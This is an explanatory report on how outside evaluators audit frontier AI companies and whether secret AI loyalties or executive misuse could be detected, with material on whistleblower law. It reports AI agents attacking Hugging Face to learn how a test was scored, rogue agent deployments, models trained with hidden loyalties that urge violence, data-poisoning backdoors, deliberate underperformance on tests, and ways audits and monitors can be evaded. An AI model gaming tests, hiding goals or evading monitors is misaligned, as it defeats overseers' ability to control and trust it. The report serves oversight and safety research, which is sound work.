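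AAL-4 is meant for that problem. The auditor would have logs that nobody could alter without leaving a trace and hardware that provides proof of what it has run, and employees would be rewarded for reporting hidden computing. Several independent teams would check the same company, so misleading one of them would not be enough. The teams could then conclude with great confidence that no executive had used a model off the record.

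An auditor still might not know what the executives had used the model for. To find out whether a chief executive had asked it for help outmanoeuvring the board, the auditor would have to read the executive's queries, which might also contain legal advice and merger plans. Independent directors, instead of management, could decide which queries the auditor may read, but that would be a weaker safeguard at founder-controlled companies such as Meta and SpaceX.

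## What have outside evaluators been allowed to examine and publish?

Nobody has yet audited an AI company at the top AI Assurance Levels, but in 2026 several companies let outsiders study internal models and records. METR, a nonprofit that studies whether AI developers could lose control of their systems, took part in all four engagements in the table. The last row covers separate agreements that OpenAI made with METR and three other evaluators.

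| Engagement | Access | Time | Who set the questions | What the company could remove | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI | Each company's best internal models, including their raw written reasoning; facts about internal use and monitoring | 16 February to 16 March 2026 | Mostly METR | Its own non-public information | AI agents could plausibly start small unauthorised operations, but not robust ones |
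| Hugging Face investigation at OpenAI | About 1,300 agent transcripts and 70,000 messages and files; no queries to the main model involved | Six days in July and August 2026 | OpenAI set the scope, with seven agreed questions | Any non-public information except the general scope and terms | About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how a test's scoring worked |
| METR's review of Anthropic's August risk report | The report, plus some evidence missing from the public version | Published 20 October 2026 | Anthropic, since METR was checking its argument | Sensitive examples | Risk was low, but the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment |
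| OpenAI's November agreements | Selected models, data and staff, depending on the evaluator | Six weeks for one evaluator, four months for another | OpenAI and each evaluator agreed a scope | Confidential information | None yet |

### The pilot with four companies

METR's pilot examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without any human's knowledge or permission. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) concluded that they plausibly could on a small scale, but could not have made the operation withstand strong security measures. METR expected this to change within months and tentatively planned a second round for late 2026.

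METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which of its non-public facts could appear in the public report. METR considered it an improvement on earlier contracts that no company could block the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made only minor edits in response.

METR acknowledged that it had not designed the pilot to provide robust accountability. A company could leave for any reason until it approved its disclosures, and METR would not have announced the departure. Readers therefore can't tell whether a fifth company started the pilot and quit. METR's website lists Amazon, along with the four known participants, as a past partner in piloting risk assessments, but this may well refer to separate work.

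METR pointed out a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. It left out some unflattering claims that it couldn't firmly defend and that mattered little to its main question. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. These choices are understandable for an assessor that needs the companies to take part again, and they probably did little harm to the finding about rogue agents. But testing a claim about power requires those comparisons, because the capability claim depends on which company is ahead and by how much.

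### Six days at OpenAI

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, METR published what it thought an independent investigation of such an incident should establish. According to The Decoder, the central questions were what "motives" drove the agents and how those motives arose from their training and working conditions. The next evening, two METR employees and a Redwood Research researcher arrived at OpenAI for a planned two-day visit.

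*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) mostly covers what the agents did between 7 and 13 July. OpenAI's scope left out earlier incidents during training, a later compromise of its infrastructure, and the company's internal investigation and planned fixes. The investigators could therefore explain a good deal about the agents' conduct but could not judge OpenAI's. Leaving out the training incidents also made it harder to answer METR's second question.

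The investigators still improved on the first explanation of the attack. OpenAI had reported in July that its agents were trying to steal the solutions to a test. The investigators found that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring worked, and OpenAI used their findings in its later report.

OpenAI invited the investigators back twice. On the second visit it answered questions about how it had assembled the data, and on the third it supplied a fuller set of transcripts, after they had pointed out gaps. The extra access counts in OpenAI's favour, and the investigators thought it greatly strengthened their work. But the two-day visit that OpenAI first planned would have left them with incomplete data.

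Even with six days, each investigator would have had to read about 72 extremely long transcripts a day to finish them all on site, before looking at any of the 70,000 messages and files. They gave most of the reading to AI agents instead. Greenblatt later wrote that the agents' output was "often missing key details, wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

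The investigators' private report to OpenAI quoted the models' raw reasoning more than 100 times. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed 30 quotations in the public version, so the investigators paraphrased some of the others. They stated that the text notes anything else OpenAI removed that was important to their conclusions. OpenAI also commented on drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone.

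On 9 September Senator Richard Blumenthal wrote to Altman that he was troubled by reports that OpenAI had restricted independent auditing of the failures (Blumenthal 2026). The letter's opening gives no details of the restrictions. Wijk and colleagues, who were there, thanked OpenAI for being very forthcoming. Their praise carries somewhat less weight because they acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after the next incident, and that this concern had affected their judgement calls while drafting, though they stood by their conclusions.

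### Reviewing Anthropic's own account

In a review, the company writes the argument and an outside evaluator checks it. METR's *Updates* page lists five reviews of Anthropic's risk reports since October 2025. For the March review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted version of its report (METR 2026). Anthropic then revised the report, and METR reviewed the new version too. For a review in May, Anthropic answered more than two dozen written questions and shared a draft of its own internal review, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026). METR tries to mark every conclusion that relies on evidence readers can't see.

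Anthropic's August 2026 risk report is 186 pages long. According to the LessWrong post *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026), it covers three dangers: misaligned models in high-stakes settings, AI that automates AI research, and chemical and biological weapons. METR's 20 October review covered the first.

METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but it attributed this mostly to the models' limited abilities and much less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. METR had also seen examples that Anthropic withheld from the public, which led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This is a good argument for letting outsiders see the withheld material.

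METR's review of the second danger, published on 5 November, bears on the capability claim. METR estimated that Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the acceleration to AI doing AI research. However, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted some of the findings that most influenced METR's conclusions about risk. These included an analysis of the bottlenecks that might slow progress, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Readers therefore can't check how long AI might keep speeding up Anthropic's research.

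### Two pledges to embed evaluators

In his September essay, Dario Amodei promised to place independent evaluators inside Anthropic and argued that they should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control". On 12 September, Sam Altman made the same promise for OpenAI, with "employee-like access". Days later, OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for assessors.

In negotiations as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Reuters also saw an existing contract that let a company stop an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions. It said that evaluators it had worked with before controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that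 it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports and said redacting confidential information was standard practice.

In September the evaluators had published a letter asking for, at a minimum, control of their findings, broad access and protection from retaliation. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. By 8 October Anthropic had become more flexible with at least some of the evaluators.

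A week later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. Anthropic can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can dispute publicly without revealing the redacted material.

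Customer data, legally privileged documents and model architecture (the internal design of the models) remain off limits to outside evaluators. Anthropic told staff that architecture information was especially likely to leak, according to The Wall Street Journal's *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. That is a plausible commercial reason for excluding it, but the exclusion has a safety drawback because some new designs may make a model's reasoning harder for people to follow.

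Only METR has this much access. Anthropic sorts evaluators into three tiers. Those in the lowest do narrow studies and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle get more information and can publish without approval. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the weapons chapter of the August risk report, is in the lowest tier. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, and is talking to Hugging Face.

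Security specialists disagreed about the value of the METR arrangement. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security called it "the best news I've seen all week". Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab", according to Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He pointed out that Anthropic had compared embedded evaluators to bank examiners, who work in larger teams and follow decades of established practice. Krell is probably right that six people will leave a lot unread. But METR has fewer than 50 full-time employees, so it has committed more than a tenth of them to one company. Doing the same at all five leading American developers would take well over half its staff.

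**What OpenAI has done.** OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. Mowshowitz and Mother Jones describe terms that differ a lot:

- Apollo Research has a team of six inside OpenAI for four months. It is testing whether models could covertly work against the company, and it will publish two reports. OpenAI can withhold information for security, technical or intellectual property reasons, and it chooses which employees the team may interview.
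- METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of a particular kind, reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. METR sets its own priorities within that run. A second, broader assessment of monitoring depends on an agreement about its scope.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as intended. It cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.
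- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug training. It will publish some of what it learns, but its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

Under these terms, the evaluators can see much less than an employee can. They have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion happens, and OpenAI restricts whom they can talk to. Mowshowitz also notes that none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices. Nathan Calvin, another critic, called METR's part "extremely narrow" but thought the agreements were a reasonable first step.

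Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed called the announcement a retreat from Altman's pledge and warned that the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had watched outside auditors bargain for small improvements in access and asked colleagues, "Why are we having these conversations at all?" All three have an obvious grievance, but Balesni saw the negotiations from inside, and the published terms support the complaint about access.

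OpenAI responded that this is only the first phase. According to ITPro, it promised more embedded engagements and argued that arrangements should vary because some investigations require long on-site work with sensitive systems, while others mostly need a finished model. It also correctly pointed out that nobody has yet settled the norms for embedded assessments, and Apollo's four-month stay is a lot more than a two-day visit.

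OpenAI's claim that more will follow is easy to check, because it plans an eight-week follow-up with Transluce in early 2027 that would include information about how test results affect decisions to release a model. If that happens and METR gets its broader assessment, OpenAI's explanation that this was a first phase will be much more credible. One reason for doubt is that OpenAI did not mention Altman's pledge and instead tied the agreements to the White House Accord, which doesn't specify employee-level access.

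Under an unusual rule in its publication terms, Apollo may not publish something it learned from an employee interview unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If an engineer told Apollo that managers had overruled a safety objection, and no document recorded the conversation, OpenAI could decline to confirm it. Apollo could then report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something and how this limited its conclusions. The rule gives some protection against publishing office rumours, but it also gives OpenAI a lot of influence over the kind of evidence least likely to be in writing. However, OpenAI may not request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions.

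### Who pays the evaluators

METR takes no payment from AI companies for its assessments and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its money comes from foundations and individual donors, and it has a small contract with the European AI Office. In August it announced about $71 million in new commitments over six months. It received $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024, according to CNBC (2026).

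METR does accept free use of the companies' models. In the Hugging Face investigation it received roughly $400,000 in credits, and OpenAI also let the investigators query its models unusually fast. Three people could not have processed so much material in the time without that help. METR can afford to refuse a company's money, but it still depended on the company under investigation for the model access it needed to analyse the evidence.

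Commercial evaluators are more exposed to financial pressure. Anthropic is paying Accenture directly for Faculty's work. It cited urgency as the reason and said that in the long run the money should come from pooled or government sources. Goodfire reportedly turned down a possible acquisition by OpenAI worth more than $5 billion, which suggests it values its independence, although its work for OpenAI looks much like contract work. Investors are also moving into the field. Vals AI, a for-profit company that builds tests of how models perform in particular industries, grew from eight employees to about 30 this year and announced a $40 million funding round.

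Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that commercial evaluators face the question "Is my business going to dry up?" One proposed remedy is for governments to license evaluators. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, helped draft such a scheme for the FRONTIER Act in Congress. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, warned that evaluators who depend on the big developers for revenue could start "rubber-stamping". California's governor signed two related bills in September, one of which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Anthropic and OpenAI supported both bills. Licensing could exclude incompetent evaluators, but evaluators will still have an incentive to please the companies they assess as long as those companies choose and pay them.

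Donations solve only part of this problem, because an evaluator with $71 million can survive losing a client but can't do its job if no company lets it in. METR has acknowledged that it depends on good working relationships with the companies, and that this affected how it designed the pilot and which redactions it challenged. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, made a similar point to Reuters about evaluators' privileged access, saying "they know that it comes at a cost".

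### Accountability without the power to compel

In these engagements, evaluators asked questions and passed judgement, as Bovens's definition of accountability requires. METR publicly called Anthropic's safety case inadequate while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares. But no company had to take part, each chose its own evaluators, and a company that disliked the first report could decline to commission a second.

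Evaluators can't impose consequences themselves, but their work can reach bodies that have real powers. METR's president, Chris Painter, gave written testimony to the US Senate on 30 September about the Hugging Face incident and similar ones across the industry. Unlike METR, senators can subpoena a company. The evaluators' reports also gave outsiders a detailed account of the attack that did not come only from OpenAI.

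None of these evaluators set out to examine how a company or its leaders use power. In the pilot, METR's definition of a rogue deployment left out agents working secretly for a chief executive, much as California's definition of catastrophic risk does. METR collected the right kind of evidence, information about how the four companies used AI internally, but it was looking for uncontrolled AI. Apollo's work at OpenAI has the same gap, because Apollo asked whether models could work against their developer.

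METR's access at Anthropic comes closest, because Anthropic cannot veto findings about its own practices. If the six METR employees happened to discover that an executive was using an unreleased model against company rules, the terms would probably let them publish that, provided they could prove it without privileged documents.

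## Could anyone tell if a company's leaders secretly used AI to gain power?

A model that secretly served its company's chief executive would have passed most of the tests that outside evaluators ran inside AI companies in 2026. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines the extreme case, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize control of a country. Much of the evidence that would expose such a plan would also expose smaller abuses, such as an executive using an unreleased model to outmanoeuvre the board.

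### Three routes to a takeover

Forethought starts from the point that Hadshar made to Qureshi, that anyone who wants to seize power needs other people's cooperation. The report describes three ways in which advanced AI could remove that obstacle:

- **Open loyalty to one leader.** AI systems replace soldiers, officials or a company's staff, and they obey whoever runs the institution.
- **Secret loyalty.** A model appears to serve its users while covertly advancing one person's interests. A chief executive could order AI researchers to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would build it into the generation after that, until governments and armies were using them.
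- **Exclusive access.** A few people have much stronger AI than anyone else for hacking, weapons design, persuasion or political strategy.

These routes also make one another easier. An executive whose AI researchers obey only him needs no human accomplice to give a model a secret loyalty. If he also has the best models, outside auditors may lack the tools to find it.

The argument depends on AI surpassing top human experts in fields such as hacking and weapons design. The risks from open and secret loyalties also depend on governments and armies giving AI a lot of independence. Forethought expects military competition to push them to do so, but armies have good reasons not to buy weapons that obey one person. In the 2025 AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson accepted that mature democracies rarely suffer military coups. He was more worried about heads of state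 who gradually remove the checks on their own power. A company's leaders would find it harder to take power than a head of state would, since they would need either a decisive technical lead or a secret loyalty that their customers' tests missed.

Forethought also concedes that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent model without anyone noticing, because the work needed many people. The danger grows as AI takes over the research, but detection methods may improve, and rival companies with equally good models could check each other's work. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only about four months, which is evidence against one company being far ahead, but that figure excludes unreleased models.

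The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested that a coup would be harder if different AI systems had different loyalties. Davidson replied that a coup might succeed with only 10 percent of military systems secretly loyal, as long as the other 90 percent did nothing during the crisis. If he is right, clearing 90 percent of the systems in an audit would not rule out a coup.

### Evidence that would expose each route

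| Route | Evidence that would expose it | How a leader might hide it |
|---|---|---|
| Open loyalty to one leader | Published rules for model behaviour, and tests of whether internal models follow them | Use an internal model that follows different rules |
| Secret loyalty | Training data and code, with a record of who changed them | Withhold or falsify the records |
| Exclusive access | Logs of internal use; test scores for the best internal and best public models | Switch off logging, or have the model do badly on tests deliberately |

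The company holds almost all of this evidence. Outsiders can read its published rules and test its public models, but employees may have versions with few safety restrictions.

Forethought wants rules that require AI systems to follow the law and to refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty or get around security. The systems should also refuse to help executives undermine oversight by the board or shareholders. An auditor who found an executive doing these things could then judge the conduct against the rules. But such rules are hard to write, because lobbying is legal and defenders have to find software flaws before they can fix them. Forethought suggests allowing some ambiguous work, logging it, and later comparing it with the person's official duties.

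To find secret loyalties, the report recommends giving auditors the training data, the training code and the code's full change history. It also recommends that several people review each change and that different teams control different stages of development. Companies could take a digital fingerprint of each finished model, a short code calculated from its weights that changes if the weights do. Comparing fingerprints would reveal later tampering, but not a loyalty trained into the model before the first fingerprint was taken.

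A powerful leader could abolish many of these safeguards. Forethought answers that a leader who did so would face consequences, especially once a contract or law requires the safeguards, and that many leaders would seize power only if an easy opportunity came up. This is reasonable, but at Meta or SpaceX, where one man controls the board, the safeguards would need support from outside the company.

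In July 2025, xAI's model Grok 4 consulted Elon Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, which summarises a 2026 paper by the same authors, xAI acknowledged the behaviour and called it an unintended result of the model's knowledge of who had made it. This is weak evidence of a plot, since a conspirator would presumably want something less obvious. But an auditor who saw only Grok's answers could not have told whether the behaviour was accidental or instructed, whereas records of who changed the training data, and why, could have shown which it was.

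### Searching the model itself

If the records are missing or unreliable, auditors can examine the model itself for a secret loyalty. Anthropic tested this approach in 2025 with the auditing game that Goyal and colleagues cite, in which separate teams tried to find a hidden objective that Anthropic had trained into a language model. The team with access to the weights and training data found it, but the team that could only query the model did not. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, add that tools for breaking a model's internal activity into recognisable features could recover hidden objectives, while asking the model directly never worked under realistic conditions.

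The game is good evidence that deep access helps, but much weaker evidence that an audit would catch a dishonest developer. In the game, the people who hid the objective also handed over the data that could reveal it, whereas a chief executive with a secret would decide what the auditors received. The teams also knew there was something to find. At a real company, auditors who found nothing would have to decide when to stop looking, and nobody would tell them whether they had missed something.

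Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested in *AuditBench* how much the hiding method matters. They trained 56 versions of a language model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery, opposition to AI regulation or a secret geopolitical loyalty. They taught each behaviour in two ways, with example conversations or with documents describing it, and used two ways of training the model not to reveal it. An AI investigator built on Anthropic's small model Claude Haiku 4.5 examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses each time.

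The investigator succeeded in 35.5 percent of its attempts using only ordinary chat, and in 58 percent using the best tool. This tool used a second AI to write many varied openings of text, which the model under investigation then continued outside its usual chat format. With it, the investigator succeeded more than 80 percent of the time on models that had learned their behaviour from documents. The tool's advantage largely disappeared on models that had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against disclosure.

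Tools that read or altered the models' internal activity were less useful than the best tools that worked from outside. This seems to contradict the result of the auditing game, but the investigator often failed to use the evidence its tools produced, so a better investigator might get more from the same access. The effect of the training method is more worrying for an audit of a company's leaders, because the developer chooses that method.

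Lamerton and Roger trained open-weight Qwen models of three sizes to be loyal to one politician. The training taught the models to encourage users who already held extreme views towards extreme acts, such as political violence, when the act would benefit that politician. The models did this in about 70 percent of test conversations that met these conditions, and in at most 1 percent of conversations about a different politician.

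The researchers then audited the models from outside, giving the auditor more information at each stage. They used five techniques, with 30 replies for each, and detected nothing until the auditor knew the politician's name. Knowing which kind of conversation triggered the behaviour didn't help. Once the auditor had the name, asking directly revealed the loyalty in up to 17 percent of replies. But in models trained on data with a smaller share of the harmful examples, no technique revealed it in more than about 3 percent.

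Screening the training data worked better. The researchers had an AI monitor rate 100 random training conversations for how concerning they looked. When 12.5 percent of the data was harmful, five of the seven conversations with the top rating came from the harmful set. When about 3 percent was harmful, one of the three top-rated conversations did, which would still be enough to start an investigation. But these models were trained to encourage violence, which is easy for a monitor to recognise. Data that trained a model to give slightly worse advice to a leader's rivals would look less suspicious. Lamerton and Roger also warn that newer methods can pass on a behaviour through data that looks innocent.

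### How many logs would an auditor have to read?

Suppose a company has 10 million logs of its staff's work with an unreleased model, and an auditor checks 1,000 at random and finds no misuse. If 0.3 percent of all the logs contained misuse, there would be about a 5 percent chance (0.997^1,000) that all 1,000 were clean. The auditor can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that less than about 0.3 percent of the logs contain misuse.

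But 0.3 percent of 10 million logs is 30,000, and an order to give an AI a secret loyalty might appear in only one. A random sample of 1,000 logs would have a 0.01 percent chance of including that log (1,000 divided by 10 million). To have a 95 percent chance of finding it, the auditor would have to read 9.5 million logs.

An AI monitor could read all of the roughly 10 million logs. If it wrongly flagged one harmless log in 1,000, it would produce about 10,000 false alarms, and a person who checked 50 a day would need 200 working days to review them. It would be much better to start with the people who could do the most damage. If 40 employees and executives can change how the company trains its models, and they account for 20,000 of the logs, the same monitor would raise about 20 false alarms.

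The monitor itself also needs checking. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites research in which 32 tampered training examples were enough to plant a hidden weakness in a safety filter. Even a sound monitor can't detect misuse if the log is missing, and only the higher AI Assurance Levels are designed to address that problem.

Random samples of training data have the same weakness. Lamerton and Roger cite a study in which about 250 tampered documents could plant a backdoor, a fixed response to a secret trigger. If those were mixed into 10 million documents, a random sample of 1,000 would have about a 2.5 percent chance of including even one. But a secret loyalty is harder to teach. In Lamerton and Roger's own experiments, a backdoor took fewer than 1,000 examples, while the loyalty needed a training set of about 60,000 conversations, so a monitor would have much more to find.

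### Banerjee's case that defenders have the advantage

In *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026), Dave Banerjee, who writes about protecting AI systems from tampering, gives five arguments that secret loyalties are easier to defend against than misalignment. Misalignment here means harmful goals that nobody intended a model to have.

He expects attackers to use automated AI researchers, so a person will have to instruct the AI in fairly plain language. Monitors could therefore focus more on what people write to the AI than on what it produces. That would make the 10 million logs much easier to review, provided the attacker can't use an unlogged channel.

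Banerjee's argument from the number of suspects is also strong. Every secret loyalty has a beneficiary, and he counts roughly 25 high-priority candidates, mostly heads of AI companies and senior officials in several countries. Including every insider with access to training would add another 500 to 2,000. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, the 2026 paper behind the research agenda, also treats the specific beneficiary as something defenders can use.

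Lamerton and Roger's results partly support this, because their auditors detected the loyalty only after learning the name. But an auditor must also guess what triggers the loyalty. Testing 25 names with 100 possible triggers, and 20 conversations for each combination, would take 50,000 conversations, or 4 million with 2,000 names. Lamerton and Roger's tests also suggest that many of those conversations would reveal nothing even with the right name, so the auditor would do best to start with the shorter list.

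Banerjee's other reasons depend more on circumstances:

- Defenders could practise inserting loyalties themselves and learn what traces this leaves. He calls this a weak claim, and it assumes that the defenders are as capable as the attacker and have as much computing power.
- One person is unlikely to corrupt every company's models, so models from different companies could check each other.
- Catching an attacker once makes a second attempt much harder, since the company can dismiss that person and prosecutors can bring charges.

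Each of these is weaker if the attacker runs the company. A chief executive may control the defenders' computing budget, and a security team can't easily dismiss a chief executive. Banerjee lists senior executives among the people he worries about most, because they can get around monitoring. He also thinks one company will more likely than not pull far ahead of the others, which would make cross-checking much less useful. He is not confident that AI companies have the necessary logging and security in place. His argument is convincing as a comparison with misalignment, but it gives little assurance about any particular company today.

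### Secrecy about the strongest models

Exclusive access to AI models has already happened. In April, Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could secure their software first. In June, it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. In September, OpenAI rated its Astra model "critical" for cybersecurity and planned to release it broadly while at first limiting its strongest hacking capabilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

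There is a good security case for giving defenders powerful cyber models first, because attackers can use a model that finds flaws as soon as they get it, while defenders need time to repair what it finds. In August AI companies and others signed a letter that called this period the "defenders' window", according to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026). Forethought agrees that people who secure critical systems should get powerful cyber capabilities first, but says several independent parties should monitor how those people use them, since someone could quietly exploit a flaw instead of reporting it.

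Measuring how long Anthropic had an advantage would require knowing when its staff began using Mythos, who had access, and how it compared with whatever staff were using by June. The gap of roughly two months between the model's announcement and its public release is not enough. The selected organisations also had access, so this case is less exclusive than a model that only a company's leaders can use.

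Cryptography shows how much harder it is to check a secret capability than a published one. In July Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One seriously weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. The other was a new way to attack a reduced version of AES, the most widely used method for encrypting data with a shared key. Neither affected systems in use. According to *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a cryptographer's blog post, outsiders can easily verify an attack like the one on HAWK by running the code and checking that it recovers keys. A modest speed-up like the one against AES takes expert checking, even with a proof that a computer can verify.

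On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They had told the US government first, and they wrote that the public faced no immediate threat. The case for secrecy is much stronger here than in July, because the algorithms are in use and publishing an attack could help criminals and spies before anyone can switch to safer ones.

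Despite the secrecy, Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the United States had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. Some attacks may also be testable in public without revealing how they work. If a company can recover secret keys, an outsider could create a key for the test and challenge the company to sign a message with it. This would work only for a complete and fairly fast attack.

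Outsiders know from the December announcement that the companies had a capability few others had, but they can't use it to check who inside each company had access before the governments knew. A trusted auditor could find this out from access logs without learning the mathematics, so the security argument for withholding the methods isn't a reason to withhold the logs from the auditor.

Both companies have also begun to publish measurements of their progress. OpenAI reported in November that, of the research tasks it gave its agents in October that would take a person two to four hours, they completed an estimated 46 percent without help, up from 23 percent in March. These figures matter because Forethought and Banerjee both expect the danger of secret loyalties to rise sharply once AI can do the research without people. But they don't show how far OpenAI's internal models are ahead of the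 ones it sells.

On 4 December Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's figures for perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI had suggested perplexity as a yardstick for industry-wide limits. Companies could roughly estimate the gap between their best internal and best public models by testing both on the same text on the same day. Kaplan argued, however, that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Scores for hacking, persuasion and AI research would more directly measure the capabilities that Forethought worries about.

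Publishing a score would reveal far less than publishing an attack, though it could still encourage rivals to speed up or thieves to target the company. Publishing the score three months late could reduce those risks. But Forethought warns that if AI starts to speed up its own development, a delay of months could hide an enormous difference in capability. An auditor or regulator would then need the current score, even if the public had to wait.

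## What can employees, journalists and courts reveal that audits do not?

An auditor with complete access logs could establish who used an unreleased model and when, but the logs would not show that a manager had overruled an objection in a meeting. Even if the auditor heard about the meeting, the company might have kept the subject out of the agreed scope or might redact it from the report. Some facts therefore reach the public only if someone who was there talks, or if a court or prosecutor makes the company answer.

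Outside evaluators see the access a company offers them but usually not the internal argument that led to the offer. METR's report on the Hugging Face break-in, for example, listed the subjects that OpenAI had left out of scope, but the public learned about the argument behind that scope from The Wall Street Journal. Mia Glaese, OpenAI's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outside groups from seeing the company's intellectual property. Tomek Korbak, OpenAI's main technical contact with METR, warned colleagues that METR would not get enough access.

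In its June 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI, Florida alleges that Sam Altman personally overruled safety staff who wanted more time to test GPT-4o in 2024, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. No court has tested the claim. An audit of the model could show that testing was limited, but not who cut it short.

Insiders who speak out can risk losing a lot of money. When the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, which put nearly $2 million of his equity at risk. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) connects his case to an open letter that 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed that June. The signatories complained that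 ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking, while many of the risks that worried them did not involve breaking the law.

### Whom the law protects

California's SB 53 partly addresses that complaint by protecting staff in two tiers, according to LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*. Any employee with a Californian employment contract is protected when reporting a violation of the law. Only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, are also protected when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no rule. LawAI considers the boundary of that group ambiguous, so an engineer who trains models might not know which tier applies until a court decides.

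The law also limits whom a covered employee may tell. The statute's text on FindLaw lists the attorney general, federal authorities, a person with authority over the employee, and a colleague who can investigate or correct the problem. It does not list journalists or outside evaluators such as METR. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that lawmakers also removed contractors from the protections before the bill passed.

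California requires large AI developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who made a report, and send quarterly summaries to their officers and directors, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025). Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* explains that an officer or director accused in a report does not receive the summary. This exclusion offers less protection at Meta or SpaceX, where the remaining directors owe their seats to the founder.

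An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that their report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. California law also lets courts award attorney's fees to employees who win.

Since 2 August 2026 the EU's Whistleblower Directive has applied to reports of AI Act violations, and it protects contractors and suppliers as well as employees, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu, though some member states may be slow to implement it. The EU's AI Office also runs an inbox through which it can ask whistleblowers follow-up questions without learning who they are, according to PPC Land's *EU AI Office opens three complaint routes covering Google and Meta systems*. The office promises to confirm receipt within seven working days and normally to report on its follow-up within three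 months, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. An engineer in San Francisco could use the inbox, but European employment protection would probably not help if a Californian employer found out.

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill in Congress, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. Sayidali and colleagues prefer this test to California's because the bill sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the bill in May 2025 and tried to fast-track it in late September 2026, but it was still pending in November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). Grassley has also offered nearly the same text as an amendment to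 the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes.

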